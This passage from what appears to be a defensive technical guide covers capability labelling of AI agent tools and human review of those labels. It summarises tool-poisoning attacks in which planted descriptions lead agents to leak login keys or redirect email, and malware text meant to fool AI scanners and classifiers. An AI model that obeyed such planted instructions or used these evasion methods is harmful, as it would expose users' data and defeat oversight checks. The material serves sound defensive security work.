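The formula assumes errors are independent, but errors on similar tools usually share a cause. If the wording of SEAgent's prompt caused the mistake on the page opener, a list with ten such tools could have ten misses. Publishers also reuse wording across their tools, so one vague template can lead to the same mistake on every tool on a server.

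Suppose the 60 sinks consist of 20 groups of three similar tools, and the model always gets a whole group right or wrong. At a miss rate of 3% per group, the chance of at least one miss falls from 84% to 46%. But each mistake now exposes three tools, so the expected number of missed tools is still 1.8. These errors are also easier to correct, since rewriting one criterion may fix the whole group.

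An average miss rate also treats all sinks as equally likely targets, but an attacker can pick the one that the model missed. That one tool may be enough for the attack, even if every other label is correct. Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system's design and its full set of tools. The attacker's message can name the tool for the agent to use. If the tool definitions and the labelling prompt are public, the attacker could also run the same model on them and look for mistakes before attacking.

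The attacker still needs a missed tool that suits the attack, and the targeted agent must have access to it. For example, a mislabelled light switch can't be used to send out a password. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by giving each agent fewer tools. An agent with 10 of the 60 sinks has a 26% chance of having at least one that was missed, again assuming independent errors at a rate of 3%.

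### When to treat "unknown" as dangerous

If the labeller answers "unknown", the host has to choose which error to risk. The choice depends on three quantities:

- p, the probability that the tool really has the dangerous capability;
- L, the average loss per session if the tool is dangerous and the host leaves it unrestricted;
- C, the average cost per session of unnecessary blocks and questions if the tool is harmless and the host restricts it.

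Treating the tool as safe has an expected cost of pL, and treating it as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. (A restriction on a truly dangerous tool also causes inconvenience, but the policy is meant to impose that.) The host should therefore treat "unknown" as dangerous when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose one session in 10,000 contains an attack that could use the tool, the agent obeys 40% of such attacks, and a successful one does $50,000 of damage. L is 0.0001 × 0.4 × $50,000, or $2 per session. If answering one unnecessary question per session takes 25 cents' worth of the user's time, C is $0.25. The threshold is 0.25 / 2.25, or 11%, so the host should restrict the tool even if it is probably harmless. If a successful attack did $500 of damage instead, L would be 2 cents and the threshold would rise to 93%, so the host should usually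 let the tool run.

A developer can estimate p by looking up the missing facts for a sample of tools labelled "unknown" and counting how many are dangerous. L is much harder to estimate because nobody knows how often attackers will try. The calculation is still useful because the answer is often the same across a wide range of guesses for L. For example, if C is $0.25 and p is 30%, restricting the tool is better whenever L is above about $0.58.

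C and L also differ between sources and sinks. An unnecessary restriction on a sink affects only calls to that tool, but an unnecessary "untrusted" label on a source can affect every later sink call in the session. If the agent usually makes four such calls, C is four times as high. L may also be higher for sources, because text from an unrestricted source can lead the agent to call its most damaging tool.

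Too many approval requests can also weaken security. Costa and colleagues warn that they lead to confirmation fatigue and leave users open to manipulation. If users begin to approve everything without reading it, restricting one more harmless tool also weakens the protection against dangerous ones. This is a reason to include the weaker protection in C, as well as the user's time.

The developer then has to make sure the rules apply the chosen default. SEAgent's attributes have no "unknown" value, and simply adding one would give inconsistent results. The injection rule checks whether a tool's sensitivity is "moderate" or "high", so it wouldn't match an unknown value and the engine would allow the call. The rules for document databases and unverified agents check whether the sensitivity is anything other than "low", so they would deny a call to the same tool. To treat "unknown" as dangerous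 throughout, the developer should write every condition as a test for the safe value, exempting a sink only if its sensitivity is "low" and a source only if its output is "trusted".

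## How a tool's description can mislead the classifier

A publisher gains when the host labels its tool as harmless, because the host then runs the tool without asking the user, and the tool completes more tasks and annoys fewer people. Honest publishers benefit from this, but a publisher who wants to steal data depends on it, since the data can leave only through a sink that the host doesn't restrict. The labelling model, or classifier, often has little evidence about a tool except text that its publisher wrote.

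Some publishers already write descriptions to influence models. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two servers that look up programming documentation, Context7 and exa-mcp-server. Exa's description praises the tool highly and strongly encourages agents to use it for any programming task, so an agent may choose it even when the user has asked for Context7. This is closer to advertising than to an attack, but a publisher could also word a description to get a milder label for its tool.

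The attacker in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) needs no access to the victim's agent. They repeatedly rewrite a tool's description, testing each version on a stand-in model, until the model chooses the tool over others and the description still looks honest. The same approach might work on labels, even with a secret labelling prompt. Keeping the prompt secret is weak protection because an attacker can roughly guess the questions in it.

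### Ways to get a false label

A dishonest publisher has several options:

- declare false annotations, for example by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only;
- leave a function out of the description;
- add text addressed to the classifier, such as an instruction or an assurance that the tool is safe;
- split a capability among several tools that each look harmless.

False annotations are the easiest to deal with, because the developer can withhold reassuring ones from the classifier. Omissions are harder to spot, and honest publishers leave functions out of their descriptions so often that an omission is no sign of bad intent.

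Suppose the job of publishing text is split between two tools, one that saves notes on a server and one that turns the saved notes into a public web page. The first only stores text, and the second takes no text from the agent, so a classifier that judges them separately may decide that neither sends data out. Together, the tools can publish a stolen password, and the host can't observe the transfer between them because it happens on the server.

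The classifier could instead read all of a server's definitions together and label what the tools can do in combination. A stricter method gives every tool on a server the labels of all the server's tools, but a harmless calculator would then count as a sink if it shared a server with a mail sender. Neither method helps if the tools are on separate servers that share storage and the definitions don't mention it.

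### Attacks on the working agent

The classifier reads a tool's description before the agent starts, and the agent reads it while working. Text that misleads one may have no effect on the other. Most research on hostile descriptions concerns their effect on the agent.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. In one experiment, the researchers connected Cursor, a programming editor with a built-in agent, to a server with a tool for adding numbers. The agent followed instructions in the tool's description to read the user's private login keys and pass them to the tool in an extra input. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog box didn't show the full input.

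Correct labels might not have stopped this. Under the policy described for the mail assistant, the host asks the user before a sink call only if the context holds both private data and untrusted text. The keys are private data, and the tool is a sink because its inputs go to an unknown publisher. But a host that checks only tool output would find no untrusted text, because the hostile text arrived in a tool definition. The host should count untrusted text as present from the start of any session that loads a definition from a publisher it doesn't trust.

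Even that would not have stopped the attack in Invariant Labs' other experiment, where Cursor was also connected to a trusted server with a mail tool. The description of the adding tool contained instructions about how to send mail, and the agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The mail assistant's policy allows the call if the user dictates the message and the agent has read no private data. A check on the recipient, like ToolFence's, would catch the call, because the attacker's address did not come from the user's request.

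Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* explains how a hostile tool can affect an agent that never calls it. The host adds the tool descriptions to the model's context as soon as it connects to a server, before any rule about tool calls applies. In the firm's tests, applications including Claude Desktop followed an instruction in a tool description to add a prefix to every shell command. The prefix opened the user's home folder to other accounts on the computer. The firm gives no success rates.

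In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks through poisoned tool definitions succeed, using 353 real tools from 45 public servers. In each test, they added one poisoned definition to a server's own tools and gave the agent a harmless request. They counted an attack as successful if the agent then tried to use one of the server's own tools for the attacker's purpose.

Across 20 model settings, an average of 36.5% of attacks succeeded. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. The most successful type, at 46.7%, altered an input to a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. Some models were more vulnerable when they reasoned before answering; for the small model Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%.

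All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current ones may differ. The study also recorded the actions the agents requested, with no policy in place to block them. But a policy relying on the poisoned tool's own label would not have helped, since a host consults that label only when the agent calls the tool.

Attackers may prefer to poison tools that would correctly be labelled harmless. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), the attacker tampers with tools that nobody regards as sensitive, because such tools get less scrutiny. In the paper's example, a user asks for a bank transfer, and the description of an account backup tool leads the agent to add an email to its plan, even though the agent never uses the backup tool.

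Criminals also use this method. SC Media reports on malware that installs its own MCP server on a programmer's computer. The server provides three tools that sound like ordinary programming aids, but their descriptions contain instructions for the programmer's AI assistant to collect passwords and login keys.

### Attacks on models that give verdicts

No published study appears to have attacked a model that assigns capability labels to tools. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025) uses hostile tool descriptions to test a related kind of model, one that checks another model's tool calls. It reads the user's prompt, the chosen tool and the tool's description, and blocks the call if it judges the call unsafe. It judges each call separately and doesn't assign lasting labels to tools.

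The closest practical evidence comes from malware scanners that use language models. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that such a scanner pastes a suspect file after its own instructions, which exposes the model to prompt injection. A prompt that places a tool's description after the labelling instructions has the same weakness.

Koi Security found a message to AI scanners in a package that posed as an add-on for a popular code checker. The message claimed that the code was legitimate, but the package stole passwords and keys from any computer it was installed on. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads. Koi, which sells its own scanner, doesn't know whether the message fooled any other product.

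Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes an earlier attempt to mislead an AI, a malware sample from June 2025 that resembled a test run and contained a message written for an AI. The attempt seems to have failed. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, the analysis system that Check Point tried still recognised the malware.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, counts 84 malware samples containing text of this kind that Cisco's security group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques shifted the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. One message reappeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. This shows that the method is easy to copy, but it doesn't show whether it worked for any of them.

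For *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), Cloudflare took 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive and inserted comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. Seven models then classified 23 versions of each script as "malicious" or "benign".

| Test condition | Scripts judged malicious |
|---|---|
| One cheaper model, original scripts | 90% |
| The same model, 20 comments added | 67% |
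| Another cheaper model, 1,000 comments added | 91% |
| All models, comments under 1% of the file | 53% |
| Files over 3 MB, whatever the comments | 12–18% |

Adding twenty comments more than tripled the number of scripts that the first model missed, but a thousand comments tended to look suspicious. The 53% is hard to interpret because such a small share of comments is most likely in a large file, and the models did badly on large files anyway. The test also included no harmless scripts, so a model that labelled every script malicious would have scored 100%.

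In an earlier experiment with short pieces of code, Cloudflare found that heavy assurances of safety made most of the cheaper models more likely to flag the code. Such assurances might have the same effect in tool descriptions, most of which are only a few sentences long. A plain false statement, such as that a tool works offline, gives the classifier fewer signs of deception.

None of these rates can be used to estimate the success rate against a capability classifier. Wang and colleagues found that such results carry over poorly. When they moved attack texts from InjecAgent, where they appear in a tool's output, into tool descriptions, almost none worked, even on a model against which 41.8% of the attacks written for descriptions succeeded. A developer has to measure the risk directly, by writing misleading descriptions for tools whose correct labels are known and checking how far the classifier's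 recall drops.

### A classifier with no tools and a fixed output format

A classifier needs no tools of its own. If it can only read a definition and return labels, hostile text can't make it open files or send messages. A fixed output format also prevents an attacker from using the classifier to pass instructions to the agent, because the program that receives the answer accepts one value from a list for each label and discards anything else.

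The format limits the classifier's possible answers but doesn't affect which one it picks. If a tool sends data out, the correct label is "yes", but the program also accepts "no", which is all the attacker needs. FIDES, the Microsoft system described earlier, uses such short answers to keep injected instructions away from the agent, but in labelling, the one-word answer itself determines the permission. Cloudflare's models could also return only two verdicts, and the added comments still changed some of their answers.

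If a tool's description leaves something out, even a classifier that reasons perfectly can give the tool a false label. Suppose two PDF converters have the same name, description and inputs, but one works locally and the other uploads every file. A classifier that sees only these definitions receives identical text for both, so whether it answers "yes" or "no" to "sends data out", it will mislabel one of them. The best it can do is answer "unknown" for both.

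SEAgent also prompts the model to explain its labels. These explanations help people check the labels, but they are free text, so hostile wording from a tool's description can end up in them. The host should store explanations separately and never show them to the agent.

Some attackers try to stop the model from giving any answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes malware containing 38 fake system messages about errors and expired credentials, meant to make an AI analyst abandon its analysis. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes another campaign, which adds text about weapons so that the scanning model refuses to continue. If a labelling program skips a tool after a refusal, the tool has no label, and an engine like SEAgent's would let its calls through. The program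 should record a refusal, an error or an invalid answer as "unknown", and the host should treat any tool with that label as dangerous.

### Removing the publisher's prose

Fetterman notes that text meant for a model has to be in plain language, so a scanner can always detect it. Detecting such text works against malware because ordinary programs seldom contain messages to an AI. But tool descriptions are written for models to read, and legitimate ones often include instructions, such as when to use the tool. A filter would struggle to tell these from malicious instructions, and would be even less likely to catch a false statement that contains no instruction.

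Alternatively, a developer could remove all the prose and give the classifier only the tool's name and parameter schema, but the publisher wrote those too, and they contain less information. The schema for `get_report`, the sales report tool described earlier, lists a customer and a month whether or not the tool also contacts an analytics service. The classifier would be harder to mislead but would have to return "unknown" more often.

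Ye and colleagues use the source code instead. Their system, TRUSTDESC, writes a new description of each tool in several steps:

1. A program finds the function behind the tool and the code it can reach. A language model then removes the parts that the tool never uses.
2. The program deletes all comments and cuts the names of functions and variables to 20 characters. Another model removes promotional words from the names.
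3. A model describes what the remaining code does.
4. An agent tests the statements in the description by running the tool, and the system drops any that turn out to be false.

The researchers tried TRUSTDESC on 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 87.7% of its tasks with the new descriptions and 84.1% with the originals, so the new descriptions lost little useful information. With Gemini 3 Flash, each description took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents. The system also removed the harmful or promotional wording from all seven publicly known poisoned tools in the test.

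Ye and colleagues attacked TRUSTDESC by having a model give functions and variables more flattering names over 15 rounds. They then offered an agent both the altered tool and the original. The agent chose the altered one between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, depending on the round, where 50% would mean no preference. The rate didn't rise steadily, which they take as a sign of robustness. But an attacker could publish whichever version did best, although chance may explain some of the variation between rounds. The experiment measured which tool the agent chose, so it can't show whether misleading names would change a permission label.

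Deleting comments also leaves other text behind, such as the message that Koi found, which was the value of a variable. A program could blank out such values too, but they can include network addresses, which the classifier may need to work out where data goes.

For permissions, a developer should show the classifier the cleaned code as well as TRUSTDESC's description of it. TRUSTDESC discards statements that it can't check by running the tool, such as those about internal details. It could discard a statement about the analytics call in `get_report`, because the call doesn't change the report that the agent receives.

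TRUSTDESC also doesn't cover remote tools or openly malicious code. Ye and colleagues assume that malicious code is absent and leave detecting it to ordinary security scanners. Even code that a developer can inspect may not be the code that runs. Koi describes packages called PhantomRaven whose visible program only printed a greeting. The harmful code was downloaded from an outside address during installation, so a classifier that read only the package would not have seen it.

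Very large files are also a problem for the classifier, as Cloudflare's results show. Extracting only the code that belongs to one tool reduces the problem. If that code still doesn't fit into the model's context, the classifier has not seen all of it, so a "no" should be changed to "unknown".

### Letting a description raise a label but never lower it

A developer can also let the classifier read the description but limit its effect. Under this rule, the starting label comes from independent evidence, such as a network call in the code or a restriction on the tool's connections. The description can add a dangerous label but can't remove one. For "sends data out", the rule gives these results:

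| Independent evidence | Description suggests "no" | Description suggests "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The code makes a network request | yes | yes |
| The network blocks all outside connections | no | yes |
| None | yes | yes |

Reassuring text now has no effect. Without independent evidence, the rule has to start by assuming that every dangerous label applies, because otherwise a tool could still avoid a label if its description left out the dangerous behaviour. As the last row shows, a developer who has only descriptions would therefore have to give every tool every dangerous label, and the host would ask for approval for almost everything.

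The developer can relax the rule where little is at stake, using the comparison described earlier for "unknown" labels. A "no" based only on a description might be good enough for tools from ordinary publishers. But results from a sample of ordinary tools are weak evidence about a tool that an attacker wrote to pass the test.

The rule also allows text to make labels too strict. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies a related attack, in which someone plants descriptions of a risk so that an agent refuses a legitimate task. A publisher who exaggerates the danger of its own tool mostly hurts itself, unless the exaggerated label is "brings in untrusted text". One call to the tool could then lead to approval requests for other publishers' tools for the rest of the session. A host can avoid this by removing a tool that causes many approval requests and does little useful work.

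If the classifier labels tools from several publishers in one request, a publisher could also write a description that influences the labels of a rival's tool. Sending each publisher's definitions in a separate request prevents this, and the classifier can still consider all the tools on one server together.

### Asking several models

Text that misleads one model doesn't always mislead another. In Cloudflare's tests, a few comments left one of the most advanced models largely unaffected, while a cheaper model missed many more scripts. Whether adding a second model helps depends on how the host combines the answers.

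Suppose a misleading description fools each of three models 35% of the time, independently of the others. (The 35% comes from Fetterman's malware tests and is only illustrative here.) If the host follows the majority, the attacker needs to fool at least two models and succeeds 28% of the time, which is hardly better than using one model. If the host applies the dangerous label whenever any model proposes it, the attacker has to fool all three and succeeds only 4% of the time, but the host gets more false alarms.

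The models' errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because all the models are open to prompt injection and many learned from similar material. If the same descriptions fool all three models, the attacker's success rate stays at 35% under either rule. And if a description omits an upload, no model can detect the upload from that description.

Giving the models different evidence is more useful than adding more models. One model can read the tool's code with the comments removed, while another reads only the description. A false statement in the description then can't influence the first model, and the developer can investigate where the two labels disagree. The host should keep the stricter label until someone has resolved the disagreement.

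### Verifying the publisher

Verification can stop a stranger from posing as a well-known company. It also identifies someone who can answer questions and may lose customers over a false description, so a developer can reasonably give more weight to a verified publisher's "no".

But a genuine publisher can still include hostile text. Jacobs reports in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* that the developer of jqwik, a Java testing library, added an instruction to its output telling AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. The developer, who opposes generative AI, hid the line from people viewing the output in a terminal. A user reported that Claude noticed the instruction and ignored it, but other agents might obey it. Checking the publisher's identity would not have helped, since the release came from the library's real developer.

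Verification also doesn't show whether a description is complete, and a publisher can change a definition after the host has approved it. Verification doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, since an established company that collects usage statistics has its own reasons not to mention this in a tool's description.

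## Human review: which labels to check and how

A person who knows how a tool is installed can correct mistakes that come from the publisher's text. For SEAgent, Ji and colleagues use hybrid labelling, in which a language model proposes the labels and people verify them. They adopted it because their benchmarks lacked detail about how the tools work. They recommend that a developer or service provider who has that detail do all the labelling.

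They argue for the hybrid method on the grounds that most of the model's labels can stand, so people need to make only minor corrections. The experiment described earlier supports the claim about the labels, since the model agreed with people on 95% of them. It is weaker evidence about the corrections, because the researchers found the errors by comparing two independent lists. In a hybrid process, the reviewer has only one list and has to notice that an entry is wrong without a second list to compare it with.

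### Start with the permissive labels

If the model misses a danger, the tool gets a permissive label. Reviewers who check only the tools marked dangerous will therefore find needless restrictions but not the dangers the model missed.

In SEAgent's table, the model labelled 32 tools as writing or executing, and the people agreed that all 32 do one or the other. The action tool that the model missed, `WebBrowserNavigateTo`, was among the 47 it labelled "read". At five minutes a tool, a reviewer could check those 47 in about four hours.

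The tools labelled "low" sensitivity are the best place to start, because that label exempts a tool from more of SEAgent's rules than a "read" label does. The model gave only eight tools the "low" label, including the page opener, so a reviewer who started with them would have reached the page opener within 40 minutes. The other 39 "read" tools still need checking, because a tool that sends mail but was wrongly labelled "read" and "moderate" would be among them.

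Labels on sources are also worth checking early, because a wrong "trusted" label lets hostile text through to every later call. In SEAgent's table, 73 of the 79 tools have a "read" or "trusted" label, so the reviewer can skip very few tools. But the reviewer can check fewer labels on each tool, since only 130 of the 395 labels could exempt a tool from a rule. Those 130 include all three labels that the people considered too permissive, as well as "local" for `TerminalExecute`, which the people and the model both got wrong.

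"Unknown" and disputed labels come next. They can wait if the host already treats them as dangerous, because until someone settles them the user faces interruptions but doesn't lose data. A sample of the restrictive labels comes last, since users will report many of the needless restrictions themselves.

The table estimates the work for one reviewer. The shares in the first two rows roughly follow SEAgent's table, and the other shares are guesses. The times are also guesses, except for the 20 minutes, which is how long the AgentBound researchers needed to write permissions for a whole server.

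| What to check | Minutes per tool | 200 tools | 2,000 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Read" tools (60%) | 5 | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Action tools with "trusted" output (30%) | 1 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| "Unknown" or disputed labels (10%) | 20 | 7 hours | 67 hours |
| Sample of restrictive labels (a tenth of all tools) | 3 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Total | | 19 hours | 187 hours |

A 20-minute review of every tool would take 67 hours for 200 tools and 667 hours for 2,000. The shorter review is manageable for 200 tools but would take almost five weeks for 2,000.

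A code scan can reduce the 100 hours spent on "read" tools by picking out those that contain sensitive operations. Shi and colleagues found such operations in fewer than a quarter of the tools on public servers. At that rate, the scan would flag about 280 of the 1,200 "read" tools, and a reviewer could check them in 23 hours. Remote tools whose code nobody can read belong in this group too. The reviewer could then sample 100 of the other 920. If all 100 labels were right, the unchecked tools could still include up to about 25 mislabeled ones, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for agents that handle only public data, but someone should check each tool before it is added to an agent that reads private mail.

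### How a suggested label sways the reviewer

These estimates assume that a reviewer who looks at a wrong label will notice that it is wrong. Experiments with other kinds of labelling give reason to doubt this assumption.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid 410 online workers to mark the themes in quotations from community discussions, such as mistrust of vaccines. Without help, the workers' majority labels overlapped 40% with GPT-4's. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, even when they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster.

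The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Its score against the workers' labels (F1, which combines missed and wrongly added labels) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels hadn't changed. A developer who scores a model against labels people made by correcting its output will also overrate it.

Themes are partly a matter of opinion, so some of this shift may be harmless. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the written rules about which figures count.

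Only four of the seven scored tables contained an error, so the 31% figure is apparently based on a single table. Still, a wrong capability label is more like a broken rule than a misspelling, because the word "read" doesn't look odd next to a tool that opens web pages.

Suppose a model misses 3% of a developer's 60 sinks, or 1.8 on average. A reviewer who catches 82% of the misses leaves 0.3, and one who catches 31% leaves 1.2. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one missed sink remains is 84% without review, 71% with the worse reviewer and 28% with the better one.

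Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, when they had to supply the right value for each one they rejected. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed. Missing more errors is still a problem for permissions, where a missed sink usually matters more than a needless question, so a review form should require the same effort to accept a label as to change it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference.

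Experts can also be misled by an AI's suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's advice and could revise their answer. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38.

### Blind labelling and what it costs

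A simple safeguard is to have reviewers answer before they see the model's label. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance on AI advice. The pathology results show that some over-reliance remains, so the program should store the reviewer's first answer and, if it differs from the model's label, send the case to someone else.

Comparing the reviewer's labels with the model's can also expose the reviewer's mistakes. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled short texts in several languages, annotators gave their own answers first and an expert later settled a set of disagreements. In several cases the model had noticed something the annotators missed, such as a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

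Blind labelling may take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators needed about 50% more time to label the emotions in Polish texts when they couldn't see the model's answers. Agreement was also slightly lower, and the team went back to showing the labels, though the test covered only 40 texts. A shared suggestion can make two people agree on a wrong answer, so lower agreement isn't necessarily worse. For a developer with 200 tools, 50% more time on the "read" tools would mean 15 hours instead of 10.

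Adding a second blind reviewer doubles the review time. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of the misses, together they catch 96%. They will catch fewer if both rely on the same incomplete description. The extra hours are best spent on tools for agents that combine private data with outside text.

Blind labelling won't work if the reviewer can guess the hidden label, for example because they know that every tool in the queue was labelled "read". To prevent this, the developer can mix in the sample of tools with restrictive labels and some tools with known dangers. The developer can also use the tools with known dangers to measure how often the reviewer catches a danger. If the reviewer recognises 18 of 20 known sinks, their true catch rate is probably between 68% and 99%.

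### Whether the model's confidence identifies its errors

The developer could save more time by asking the model to rate its confidence in each label and reviewing only the doubtful ones. SEAgent's prompt requires an explanation but no confidence rating, so nobody knows whether this would have caught the page opener's wrong label. It might not have, because the mistake probably came from the wording of the prompt, and a model that applies a criterion as written is unlikely to report doubt.

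On other labelling tasks, results are mixed on whether a model's confidence shows which labels are right. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) includes a task about empathy on which a model gave 78% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.9. Only 38% of those labels were right, barely above the task's base rate of 37%. On most of the other tasks, labels with higher confidence tended to be right more often.

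The meaning of a confidence rating also depends on the model. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), on labelling educational material, found that agreement was 54 percentage points higher for Claude Opus's high-confidence labels than for its low-confidence ones. GPT-4o never gave a rating above 0.9, so accepting only labels rated above that would send all its labels to people. Gemini Flash rated over 91% of its labels at 0.7 or higher, and its ratings below 0.9 carried almost no information.

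A developer can test the model's confidence ratings on tools whose labels people have already checked. If the errors cluster among the low ratings, unchecked tools with low ratings should be reviewed sooner. But permissive labels with high ratings should still be reviewed, because an attacker needs only one sink that the model confidently mislabelled.

Disagreement between models can also help identify which labels to check. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses it instead of confidence to select historical documents for review. Disagreement, too, is more useful for adding tools to the review queue than for removing them, because models often make the same mistakes. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), on checking company accounts, warns that when models share a mistake, combining their answers can produce the wrong label.

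### What the reviewer needs to see

Someone who receives only a description and a proposed label can do little more than judge whether the two sound consistent. The reviewer also needs the written criterion, the code or credentials behind the tool, and the policy consequence of the label. For `execute_sql`, the database tool mentioned earlier, a review form might contain the following:

| Item | Content |
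|---|---|
| Definition | Runs a database query; one input, `query` |
| Criterion | Could any input make the tool change or delete something? |
| Code | Passes the query to the database unaltered |
| Credentials | A database account that can only read |
| Consequence of answering "no" | The agent may run any query without asking, even after reading a stranger's email |

The answer is "no", because the database will refuse any attempt to delete something with the tool's account credentials. The definition and code alone would suggest "yes". The reviewer should record the account as the reason for the label, since the label is correct only while the tool uses that account.

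Showing reviewers the consequence of a label matters most when the labelling criterion is flawed. "Read" looks like the right label for the page-opening tool under the wording of SEAgent's prompt, but a reviewer is more likely to hesitate on learning that this label lets an agent open any address after reading hostile mail. However, a reviewer who wants fewer interruptions could also choose a label for its consequence, so the form should ask the factual question first and show the consequence afterwards.

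Reviewers should also give their own answer before they see the model's explanation. According to the research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, although they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check an explanation like "Line 40 sends the query to an outside address", but not a paragraph on why the tool seems harmless.

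Kellogg suggests asking whether a tool marked red really is red, and whether there are times when it isn't. For a permissive label, the reviewer should reverse the second question and look for any input or installation that would make the tool dangerous.

### Who should judge, and what to record

One reviewer may not know enough to settle every label. A security engineer will recognise that a web address can carry stolen data, but the person who installed the tool knows which account it uses. The staff who work with a database know whether it contains confidential patient records. The developer can send each question to the person who can answer it.

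People aren't better than models at every label. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, an expert judged codes without knowing whether a person or a model had applied them. The expert clearly preferred the human work on 15 codes and consistently preferred the model's on 12. The same may be true of capability labels, in which case a developer can have reviewers spend more of their time on the labels where people do better.

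Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, even on a task with objective answers, but also rejected more correct figures. The study doesn't prove that scepticism caused the difference, but a review team could reasonably include at least one sceptic. It should avoid giving the final say to someone whose project will run faster if the tool is labelled harmless.

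For each label, the record should contain:

- the reviewer's first answer, the model's answer and the final label;
- the fact that settled it, such as a line of code or an account's permissions;
- the version of the tool and of the criteria;
- the reviewer's name and the date.

A reason such as "the account can only read" is more useful to a later reviewer than "looks safe" because it states a fact that anyone can check, and it takes no longer to write.

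### When the criteria are at fault

Some disagreements recur on similar tools, which suggests that the criterion is unclear. Of the 19 disagreements in Ji and colleagues' table, 12 fall into three groups.

| Unclear question | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Does an action count as "write" or "execute"? | 4 |
| Is public information about a person sensitive or personal? | 5 |
| Can a service's record of the user's own data contain hostile text? | 3 |

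The group about public information includes tools that look up profiles on GitHub and Twitter, search for people by name, and show reviews of doctors. SEAgent's prompt defines public data as "general" but sensitive details that people accidentally disclose in public as "personal", so a labeller can defend either label for a public profile. Adding one sentence to the criteria could settle all five labels, whereas correcting them one at a time would leave the same conflict for the next such tool.

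Sometimes a question has no clear answer. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the labels in a public archive, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with help. Then a radiologist and two trainees graded the images independently and discussed the ones they disagreed on. They placed 23 of the 50 in a grade too uncertain to count as either healthy or diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with help, which could be chance.

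Much of the apparent benefit had therefore come from images without a definite answer. If informed reviewers often disagree about a capability, the developer should likewise revise the question before concluding that the reviewers or the model made mistakes, perhaps by splitting the label in two or allowing "unknown". The model then has to relabel every tool that the new wording could affect, including tools everyone had agreed on.

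### Reviewing labels or approving every call

A developer could skip label review and instead have users approve each tool call and its inputs. Users may then stop reading the prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the programming agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, although they may often do so for reasons other than safety.

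An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

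Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even if people were three times as alert with their own files, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Users also avoid the prompts by writing rules that allow some shell commands without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a program such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. Such a rule works like a permissive label, except that a user wrote it in the middle of a task and nobody reviewed it.

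Reviewing labels also takes less time per user when many people use the same tools. A user who answers 50 prompts a day, at 10 seconds each, spends about 35 hours a year answering them. Reviewing 200 tools takes about 19 hours on the estimate above and benefits every user, although someone has to repeat part of the work when tools change. Label reviewers can get tired too, so short sessions and tools with known dangers are useful throughout the review.

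Accurate labels let the host limit its prompts to calls that depend on an input only the user can judge, such as the ID of the homeowner's daughter. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a developer shouldn't rely on users to catch what the label review missed.

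## Keeping labels valid and enforcing them in use

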